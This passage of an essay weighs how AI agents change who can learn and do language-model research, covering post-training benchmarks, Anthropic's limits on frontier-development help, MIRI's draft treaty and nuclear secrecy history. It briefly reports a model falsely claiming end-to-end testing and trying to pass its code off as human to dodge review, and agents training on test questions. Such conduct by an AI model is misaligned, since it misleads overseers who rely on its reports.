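The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap usually reported as 17%. The newsletter Engineer's Codex gives the difference as 0.738 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it. The AI group's median time was about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

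The largest gap was on questions about debugging. According to The Decoder, the engineers without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand how the library behaved.

Some engineers who used AI did well. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with, so we can't be sure the others would have learned as much by copying them.

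A 20-minute task is also very different from hundreds of hours of study. Deep learning students who let AI write their first few programs have time to catch up later, though they could fall further behind with each assignment. The result for debugging is the most worrying, because a practitioner must be able to find faults that produce no error message, like the learning rate in the first section that kept a network from learning. Students who always give such problems to an AI system may never learn to recognise them.

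The trial used a general coding assistant, so it provides little evidence about AI tutors designed to give hints and withhold finished code. The study of learning time proposed earlier could include a third group that uses such a tutor. All participants would take the practical tests once with AI and once without, to separate what they had learned from what they could do with help.

### Agents that post-train models

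An agent is a language model connected to tools so it can run programs, read the results and choose the next step. Several recent studies have used a set of tasks called PostTrainBench to measure how well agents do post-training. An agent typically gets a small pretrained model, one GPU and ten hours to improve the model's score on a test of a subject such as school mathematics or programming. Researchers then compare the result with the post-trained version that the model's developer released.

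Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 of these runs. They describe agents as reliable at carrying out a plan, although about a third of the runs never started any training. The agents fixed bugs and adjusted settings but almost never changed the training method, the source of data or the order of the stages. The agents made such a change from one training run to the next in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%).

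The first approach depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's Claude Code usually trained all of a model's parameters, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained only a small set of them.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 closed 48.6% of the gap between a 1.7-billion-parameter model and its developer's post-trained version. Lim and colleagues then gave it a journal, a library of known techniques and a second agent to review its results, which raised the figure to 75.1%. The main agent followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions for improving its current approach and none of the 21 for switching to another. In one run it wrote a program for reinforcement learning but never used it. When a person told the agent to switch approaches halfway through, it scored up to 17.44 points higher than when it continued alone with the same remaining budget.

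Newer agents get closer to the developers' results. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 4.5 to 36.5, about 79% of the way to the 44.8 scored by Alibaba's own version. The model the agent trained was better than Alibaba's at calling software functions (93.5 against 84.0) but much worse at open-ended requests (13.6 against 49.2).

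With more time and computing power, agents have closed the gap completely. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a machine with eight GPUs. The agents started from the same kind of 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and worked for 104 hours without research advice from people. The GPUs and agents together cost about $12,000.

| | Tests the agents could use | Tests they didn't know about |
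|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before post-training | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' best version | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's version, July 2025 | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents' model beat Alibaba's version by too little to mean much, and it was slightly behind under the settings the agents had worked with. But a tie is impressive, especially on tests the agents had never seen.

The agents achieved their results by combining known methods, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, averaging the parameters of different models, and training models on their own best outputs. They also built on one another's work, and every new best model after the first 21 hours combined training by several agents. But within an hour of starting, all four had chosen the same public collection of worked reasoning, and they tested few alternatives. They checked the format, length and difficulty of their training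 examples but rarely checked whether the answers were correct.

People had made the agents' task much easier. Zhou and colleagues supplied working starter code, prepared datasets and a test program that the agents couldn't alter. They had improved these tools after watching agents struggle in earlier attempts. Alibaba had already pretrained the model, and stronger models had written much of the public training data. So the result shows that agents can replace a team of engineers in post-training a small model under good conditions, but it doesn't show that they can run a frontier project.

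Frontier developers' own assessments are more cautious. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 judged that the model wasn't close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In one case, the model falsely reported that it had tested some work from end to end. In another, it tried to attribute its code to a human to avoid a second review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, still placed the newer model well below the company's researchers. Anthropic has some reason to give a low estimate, because a higher one could oblige it to take more precautions, but the outside evaluator METR reached a similar conclusion.

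### Parameter Golf

More people can try research on small models when agents write much of the code. In OpenAI's 2026 contest, Parameter Golf, entrants had to build the best language model they could within 16 megabytes, including the training code, and train it in ten minutes on eight H100s. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries in eight weeks, and that the vast majority mentioned using agents.

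According to OpenAI, agents made it easier to take part, because entrants could set up experiments faster and find their way around unfamiliar code. They also made unusual ideas easier to try. Half of the listed entries in the experimental category beat the baseline score of 1.22 bits per byte of text, where lower is better, and the best reached 1.12.

The contest is weaker evidence about how much skill people needed. Nobody compared entrants who used agents with similar people who didn't, and OpenAI sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in crediting agents. Free computing also helped. The cloud company Runpod provided $1 million of it, or about $900 each if split equally among the roughly 1,100 entrants mentioned in Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf*. At $3 per GPU-hour, a ten-minute run on eight H100s costs $4, so $900 would pay for more than 200 attempts.

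Many entries made only small changes to the current leaders. This spread good ideas quickly, but other people's agents also sometimes copied entries that got very good scores by breaking the rules. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of entries, more than its staff could inspect, so it built an agent to pick out those that needed human review. Agents had made it easy to produce results, but OpenAI still needed people who could tell whether the results were valid.

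### A physicist with an agent and rented chips

Suppose a plasma physicist wants a small model that answers questions about her laboratory's instruments. The data are confidential, so the model has to run on the laboratory's own computer. She writes some Python but has never studied deep learning. She downloads a 4-billion-parameter model, rents a secure machine with eight GPUs for about 100 hours, and uses one agent. If this takes a quarter of the Athanor budget, she would spend about $3,000, but a single agent might do worse than four that can share their progress.

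| Step | Does it need her judgement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to train a model | Yes | An existing model that can search the manuals might be enough |
| Write the final test | Yes | She knows which answers are right, and must keep the test from the agent |
| Rent the GPUs and install the software | Very little | The agent can work through most errors, but she should limit its spending |
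| Collect and format the training text | Some | The agent can do the processing, but she has to decide which records it may use |
| Check the answers in the training data | Yes | Agents often overlook wrong answers |
| Run the training and fix crashes | Little | Agents do this fairly well |
| Adjust the learning rate and other settings | Little | The agent can try many values and compare the results |
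| Change the method when progress stops | Yes | Agents tend to keep refining their first approach |
| Decide whether the model is good enough | Yes | An agent may have trained on test questions or reported a test it never ran |

Most of these judgements draw on her experience as a physicist. To check 10,000 training answers, for example, she can read a random sample of 100. If 5% of all the answers are wrong, the chance that her sample contains no errors is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Reading the sample takes an afternoon and requires knowledge of the instruments, but not of neural networks.

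Changing the method is the main exception. She has to know that reinforcement learning exists and that it might help when supervised fine-tuning stops improving the model. She could probably learn enough to make that decision in a few weeks, instead of the months it would take to become a practitioner. That is a guess, since none of these studies measured how well beginners can supervise agents. She also couldn't find a fault that the agent missed, though her test would at least show that the model didn't work.

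The physicist would be much less likely to succeed if she wanted to pretrain a model like Hugging Face's SmolLM3, and she would have to pay for hundreds of GPUs. An agent could have run the comparison that revealed the fault in that model's training, but someone still had to decide that the disappointing scores justified the delay.

This makes premise 3 less convincing for large models. The first section imagined a world with enough compute for only ten advanced systems. If agents let 25 people do the work of 100, the number of possible teams in that world would rise from 10,000 to 40,000, but those teams could still build only ten systems.

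### Anthropic's limits on help with frontier development

A company that sells access to an agent can block its use for some tasks. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The launch announcement described automatic checks for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer any flagged request, and the user would see a notice.

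Anthropic left a fourth set of checks out of the announcement but described it in the model's 319-page system card. These checks covered the development of frontier language models. Fable would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful without notifying users. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

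Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude could speed up other developers whose safety measures might be worse than Anthropic's, though it said it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Understanding AI inferred in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the company was worried about rivals, especially in China.

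People quickly objected, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Two of them, Nathan Lambert and Jeremy Howard, teach free courses mentioned earlier. Lambert objected to losing access to the best models without being told. Howard argued that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy supported the claim that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, thought concentrating these abilities in a few companies would slow science.

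The secrecy would have been especially bad for learners. A student who gets a poor answer from a model normally has some chance of working out why. If the company has secretly weakened the answer, the student may conclude that a sound idea doesn't work.

Anthropic backed down on the secrecy within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and the company apologised. By June 11 it had revised the system card to say that flagged requests would go openly to an Opus model. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

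The restriction remains in force. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, lists three examples: infrastructure for training across many machines, the design of AI chips, and low-level programs for certain non-standard chips. Flagged requests like these now go to Opus 5. Some of these topics are close to Stanford's second assignment, in which students spread training over several GPUs, but the checks are meant for frontier work. Anthropic says its checks for frontier development, biology and distillation had the lowest rates of wrongly flagged requests as of September 2026, but it gives no figures.

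### Whether control over models can restrict entry

AI services are easier to control than textbooks in one respect, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, while a government can't recall a book that people have already downloaded. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone three days after its launch, when the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. The model remained unavailable until the government lifted the order at the end of June.

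For small projects, losing access to the best model may not matter much. In preliminary runs, Lim and colleagues found Fable 5 less reliable at post-training than the older Opus 4.6, partly because newer models sometimes trained on the test questions. GLM-5.2, which comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and isn't subject to Anthropic's limits, closed 47.1% of the gap to the developer's version, almost the same as Opus 4.6.

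Better tools can also make up for some of the difference between agents. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents organised procedures for planning, preparing data, training and testing. These raised the PostTrainBench score of DeepSeek's V4 Flash from 12.1 to 19.6, and that of GPT-5.4 from 23.2 to 26.9. The successor to V4 Flash is free to download, and no one can recall the copies people have downloaded.

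A restriction on the best models can therefore slow newcomers only to the extent that those models are better than the alternatives. At present the difference seems small for post-training a 4-billion-parameter model. It could be larger for the work that Anthropic restricts, such as training across thousands of chips, but the published tests don't cover that. People who lose access keep what they know and can still learn the subject and do the work themselves, though more slowly.

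The difference could become much larger if a company develops a model that can replace its senior researchers. Anthropic already reserves Claude Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, for organisations that apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A company could keep an automated researcher only for itself. Outsiders would still have the free courses, but they would compete with a company that could add thousands of skilled automated researchers by buying more chips.

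## Proposals to restrict who may learn, research or build

Anthropic can stop its own models from helping other developers, but only governments could forbid people to teach, publish or do AI research. According to conclusion B, a ban on teaching would come too late, because copies of the teaching material are all over the world and people can learn from them in months. Most of the actual proposals target something other than teaching.

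A law could restrict the teaching of known methods, the publication of new ones, certain kinds of research, the companies or models allowed to operate, or the chips and training runs that developers use. Several proposals would limit training runs. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill in September 2026 that would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and later allow only chartered companies to build them.

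The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, advocates limits on research and publication. It expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025, written by Scher and colleagues, would also forbid several kinds of help, including teaching.

Neither treaty draft would license individual researchers or limit introductory courses. The American bills of late 2026 wouldn't either, as reporters and sponsors describe them. So conclusion B is mostly an argument against a measure that these proposals don't contain, though MIRI's draft comes closest.

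### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody knows how to make such a system safe, so they want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Under their proposal, people could still use today's models.

MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement gives its compute limits. Developers would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10²² FLOP. The agreement would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP and all training above 10²⁴. Owners would have to move any group of chips with more combined computing power than sixteen H100s into a monitored building. The table shows how the three proposals would treat new training runs as large as some described earlier.

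| A new run the size of | Compute (FLOP) | MIRI | Miotti | Sanders–Casar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, January 2026 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 5 × 10²² | Needs approval | Regulated | Allowed |
| SmolLM3 | 2 × 10²³ | Needs approval | Regulated | Allowed |
| Apertus | 6 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned | Banned | Paused |

No assignment in Stanford's CS336 comes near any of these limits. But under MIRI's draft, EleutherAI's volunteers would have needed permission from two governments to train GPT-NeoX-20B, and could have used only approved methods.

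Scher and colleagues think limits on compute alone would soon stop working. Better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of AI by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, keeping the same control over what people can build would mean lowering the limit from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible. Progress could also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

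Miotti's treaty would cap compute without directly restricting research. Governments would review the cap at least once a year and lower it as methods improved. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ after ten years. That is less than half of what nanochat's run used, so a hobbyist could no longer legally repeat that run. People who want to keep technical education open therefore have some reason to prefer a narrow limit on frontier research over a cap that keeps falling.

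### Restricted research in MIRI's draft

Article VIII of MIRI's agreement restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- decentralised training that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored buildings, and methods designed to get round the compute limits
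- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

A new international body would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and made it available for review. The draft leaves a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, to decide which topics belong in each class. The division could change the boundary later.

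Under Paragraph 4, member countries may not support prohibited research or pass it on. The forbidden kinds of help include teaching, publishing, funding, supervision and supplying controlled chips. Scher and colleagues made the list long to cover projects split between countries, such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The paragraph binds governments rather than lecturers, so its effect on a classroom would depend on the laws each country passed to carry it out.

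To check compliance under Article IX, each government would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers working close to the restricted areas, explained the rules to them and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on related ones, monitor their employment, and place auditors in organisations such as former AI companies. If an engineer left OpenAI to teach mathematics at a school, inspectors might interview her and record each later change of job. Scher and colleagues also mention paying people with restricted expertise to do other work, as governments did with Soviet nuclear scientists.

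An earlier draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader. Its Article VIII covers any improvement to frontier methods, however small, that raises capabilities or efficiency. It also covers training methods designed for consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Article IX would let inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment.

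Both drafts mention teaching, but the November version omits whereabouts and explicitly permits research on particular applications. It also restricts efficiency gains only if they are dramatic. A hobbyist who made nanochat's training 2% faster with a trick that also worked on frontier models would be doing restricted research under the earlier draft, but probably not under the later one.

### A lecture, an assignment and a tutorial

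A lecture on backpropagation would be legal under either version. Paragraph 4 forbids teaching prohibited research, but explaining a method that every developer already uses does not advance the frontier. Neither draft treats learning as restricted research, even though the lecture might inspire a future frontier researcher. The Research Controls division could try to widen the definition to cover the lecture, but conclusion B is a good argument against ever doing so.

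CS336's scaling assignment is less simple, because developers use scaling laws to plan their largest runs. It is probably legal too, since students use at most 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on experiments, a five-thousandth of the amount that needs approval, and apply a method that is already public. But if a student found a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, she would have done restricted research by accident. Article IX provides a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries. She might not be able to publish her result, and Stanford might not be able to teach it the following year.

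This would affect courses more than any rule about existing material would. CS336 has stayed current by adopting newly published methods, such as the one behind DeepSeek's R1. If the agreement had been in force, DeepSeek could not legally have published a comparable advance, and CS336 would have had nothing new of that kind to teach. The course would stay roughly as it was when the agreement took effect, apart from new applications and whatever the authorities allowed researchers to publish.

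A tutorial on decentralised training is the hardest of the three, because Article VIII names the subject. Suppose the tutorial only explains the public method that Prime Intellect used to train INTELLECT-1. Paragraph 4 has no exception for work published before the agreement, so if the division prohibited research on decentralised training, a lecturer who explained an old paper might be teaching prohibited research. A lawyer could reply that old results are no longer research, and the wording supports either reading.

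The earlier draft is worse in this respect because it covers "distributed or decentralized training methods" without requiring that they help anyone escape monitoring. Read literally, that could include methods like those in Stanford's second assignment, in which students spread training over several GPUs.

Conclusion B applies to the tutorial. Anyone who wants the method can already download it, so the ban would mainly stop people who obey the law. It might still have some effect, since fewer people would learn the method and improve it, and a project that needs many contributors couldn't recruit them openly. But an exception for teaching material published before the agreement would weaken the ban only slightly, and lecturers wouldn't have to guess what they may explain.

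### How many people inspectors would have to follow

Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce limits on research partly because so few people can do the research. Their estimates of the number who can do it range from a few hundred to tens of millions.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief, and an interview with a head of research at Amazon |
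| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | None given |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Staff numbers at ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of Hugging Face, students of Andrew Ng's course and numbers of programmers |

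In a 2025 interview, David Luan, the Amazon manager, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would give an enormous computing budget to build a frontier model. The figure of 5,000 is rougher. The six author lists contain 2,708 names, and Scher and colleagues nearly doubled this to cover companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough information. Author lists can also include people who only labelled data, as DeepSeek's do. The largest estimate draws on the 4.8 million students of Ng's course, many of whom may never have finished it.

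Free education clearly enlarges the outermost group. It probably enlarges the conference group too, because some people who start with free courses go on to publish research.

The effect of free education on the two smallest groups is harder to judge. Companies can recruit from outside the field, as Anthropic does, but most of the known newcomers became frontier team members at such a company, using its chips and learning from its researchers. An agreement that shut down frontier projects would also end this way of gaining experience, and free courses couldn't replace it. The number of experienced people would then grow slowly, if at all.

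A secret project could train its own staff. Suppose 10 million people have basic knowledge, and 1 in 10,000 of them could learn to do restricted research alone and would be willing to break the law. That makes 1,000 people who are not on any company's staff list, compared with the 5,000 people inspectors would already be following. If the proportion were 1 in a million, there would be only ten. No one has measured this proportion, and it would depend on the penalties and on how much AI assistants could help.

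The argument that restrictions are feasible is fairly strong for a rule that stops the leading companies from continuing their work, because it applies to few people and they are easy to identify. The argument is weaker for a rule that must stop everyone who might have a useful idea.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how countries could check that others are obeying limits on research, and lists 28 measures. It does not settle which research to ban. The possible offenders include governments with secret projects, established companies, and academics or small groups acting alone.

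| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, review of papers before publication |
| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Looking for new methods in training code, monitoring requests to AI models |
| Keeping dangerous abilities and methods from spreading | 3 | Limiting AI that can do AI research, keeping unpublished methods secret |

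Five of the measures, such as public warnings from national leaders, are not verification in the usual sense. Others are weak. For example, scientists have not established that lie detectors work for screening, and signed statements from employees wouldn't stop a competent cheat.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects from offenders, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known companies, AI systems could read code and research documents and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect the companies' other secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure the company showed the system all its code and that nobody could trick the system.

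Another promising measure is to review the training code on large monitored clusters. A small group might invent a better training method on unmonitored chips, but it would need far more chips to build a powerful model with that method. If it rented them from a monitored data centre, inspectors could see that its code contained an unfamiliar method. Review would therefore make such an invention much less useful, though it wouldn't prevent it. A government with a large secret data centre could avoid the review.

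The small group's early work would be very hard to detect. According to a study Scher cites, developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. MIRI's draft would let people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored buildings, so the group wouldn't have to hide its chips. Its main difficulty would be finding out which ideas still worked at a larger scale.

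Laws can discourage research that inspectors would never find. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, as companies lost investors and researchers avoided the risk of punishment, but calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, an efficiency gain that used to take eight months would take about 7 to 67 years. The slowdown could be smaller if the people who continued were unusually good, or larger if they couldn't share their results.

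AI systems could make this estimate useless. Scher expects them to do a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any experts. An agreement could limit code to 5% of new models' training data to make them worse at research, but this would not affect capable models people have already downloaded.

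Some of the 28 measures would affect free education indirectly. Researchers in high-risk fields would have to register their plans and submit papers for review, and could no longer develop their code in public. Projects like nanochat depend on public code, and courses like CS336 depend on published papers. But Scher accepts that people outside the leading organisations would still have whatever knowledge they could get from the open-source community, which might be several months behind the frontier. MIRI's own proposal for verification therefore assumes something close to conclusion B.

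### Objections to restricting research

One objection is that governments couldn't enforce the rules. People can have ideas anywhere and test many of them on a few chips. Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want legal jobs and the respect of their colleagues, so a ban could work without catching everyone. That is a good answer for companies and most academics, who usually publish their work and need funding, but it is less convincing for governments, which can pay researchers, protect them from punishment and keep a data centre secret. Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult problem.

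Surveillance is a more serious drawback than MIRI's short list of measures may suggest. The measures include software that monitors employees' devices, false recruitment offers and inspection of what people ask AI models. A government could use them to harass its critics or suppress legitimate research, as Scher acknowledges. Scher and colleagues propose narrow powers, international oversight and openness about how governments use them. They also point out that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance. This shows that the measures are feasible, but more surveillance could still do harm. How intrusive the measures are depends largely on how many people they cover. Interviewing a few thousand former employees of AI companies would intrude much less than monitoring 70,000 conference attendees, let alone everyone who has taken a free course.

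The draft would also concentrate power. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus and can veto changes to the definition of restricted research. Researchers elsewhere would have to follow rules their governments had little influence over. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is strongest if a company is close to building a superintelligence it can control. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will know how to control one in time, though they could still argue that an uncontrolled system would be even worse.

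Some safety researchers object that a research ban would slow work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experiments on more capable models could reveal problems that smaller models don't have, and the models could help with the research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might be unable to solve the problem, or might not be trustworthy enough to help, and that a long halt would give people more time. The authorities they propose could also approve particular training runs for safety. The disagreement is partly about whether alignment research is held back more by a lack of time, which a halt would provide, or by a lack of capable models to study, which a halt could prolong.

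Much of ARENA's course would probably remain legal under MIRI's draft. Participants could still study how existing models work internally and test them for dangerous behaviour. Their work on reinforcement learning would be closer to what the draft prohibits if they tried to invent better ways of training general-purpose models instead of learning published methods.

The prohibited research is also hard to define. Researchers often don't know how important an improvement is until they try it on a larger model, so neither they nor the authorities could always tell in advance whether a project would bring superintelligence "materially" closer. Pre-registration could prevent some accidental violations, but careful officials might refuse many harmless projects. MIRI's draft leaves these decisions to its Research Controls division, and Scher's later paper doesn't propose a boundary either.

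### What the American bills regulate

The bills before the US Congress in late 2026 are mostly about developers and their models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23, is the most severe. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the most advanced development until the department had staff and clear rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

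*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would punish building or deploying a system, or trying to get round the pause, but not learning how such systems work.

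The sponsors' definition of superintelligence includes even a system that someone could easily modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This might worry a hobbyist who wanted to fine-tune a very capable open-weight model, although she would have little to fear if she only studied the model's published design.

Three other bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

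- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards.

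The SAFE AI Act comes closest to restricting research. Officials could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities, or how much it put into developing them. They could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this would let officials ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, and AI could advance a lot before then.

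Such limits would apply inside companies that build frontier models. A company could still hire people who had learned from free courses, but it would have to keep them involved in its research and show officials what its models could do. The government would have only a few companies to inspect and wouldn't need to know who had watched a lecture or downloaded a textbook.

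## Past limits on teaching and publishing, and what the law allows

The American bills of late 2026 would not restrict teaching, but governments have restricted teaching and publication in other fields. The United States did so in nuclear physics and later in encryption, and several countries have excluded or screened foreign students in subjects with military uses. These cases give some idea of what similar rules for AI could achieve and whether American courts would allow them.

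### Physicists who censored themselves

Physicists made the first attempt to keep nuclear research secret, without any government telling them to. Early in 1939, several realised that a uranium nucleus might release neutrons when it split. If those neutrons split further nuclei, they would start a chain reaction and possibly make a bomb feasible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject so that German scientists couldn't learn from them. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed in March to go along with the majority.

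Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider pact. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and several American groups agreed.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, Smyth attributed the refusal to an American letter published before everyone had joined. Weart, who drew on private papers and interviews, found that the team also refused because they believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away and feared that rivals would publish first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the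 edge of Columbia's scientific community. Their refusal ended the plan, and most physicists went on publishing for another year.

A second attempt, which worked better, began in June 1940, when the American physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information* (2002), describes one result that American scientists withheld, a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. APS News (2024), the newsletter of the American Physical Society, reports that the society's journal *Physical Review* published the withheld studies in 1946.

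By the time Breit's committee started work, journals had already published the discovery of fission, the release of neutrons and the kind of uranium involved. The committee couldn't undo this, but it could hold back later results. This is consistent with Conclusion B, which applies only to knowledge that is already public. The committee also had an easier job than a modern regulator would, because it dealt with a few laboratories and journal editors, whereas AI researchers can post papers and code online without asking an editor.

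### Information that is secret from the start

After the war, Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary system with a law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them and generating nuclear power. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning it is restricted from the moment someone creates it. The restriction can also apply to people who have never worked for the government.

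According to Quist, the first draft of the Act would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, so the final Act controlled both. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement needs a similar line for AI research.

A definition as broad as the Act's would do a lot of damage in AI. If Congress restricted "all data concerning the design or manufacture" of advanced AI, Stanford's scaling assignment would probably be Restricted Data, and a student's own idea for a better way to set the learning rate would become Restricted Data once written down.

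The main court test of the Atomic Energy Act came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same information in public sources, but in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* the judge ordered it not to publish. He believed this was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history.

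The judge accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb "in the basement" and that a country would need a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled scientists to do it. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get a bomb sooner. In his view, wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war.

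The order achieved little. Other publications printed the information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court decided whether the judge had been right.

Teachers have reason to worry about the government's argument that collecting and combining public information, as a good textbook does, could make it dangerous enough to restrict. The judge gave some weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts. But he also found that the article contained vital concepts that weren't public, so the case doesn't show that a court would stop a course made up entirely of published material.

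### The Nth Country Experiment

The American government had already tested how effective secrecy about weapon design was. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two later left. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily another country could get the bomb.

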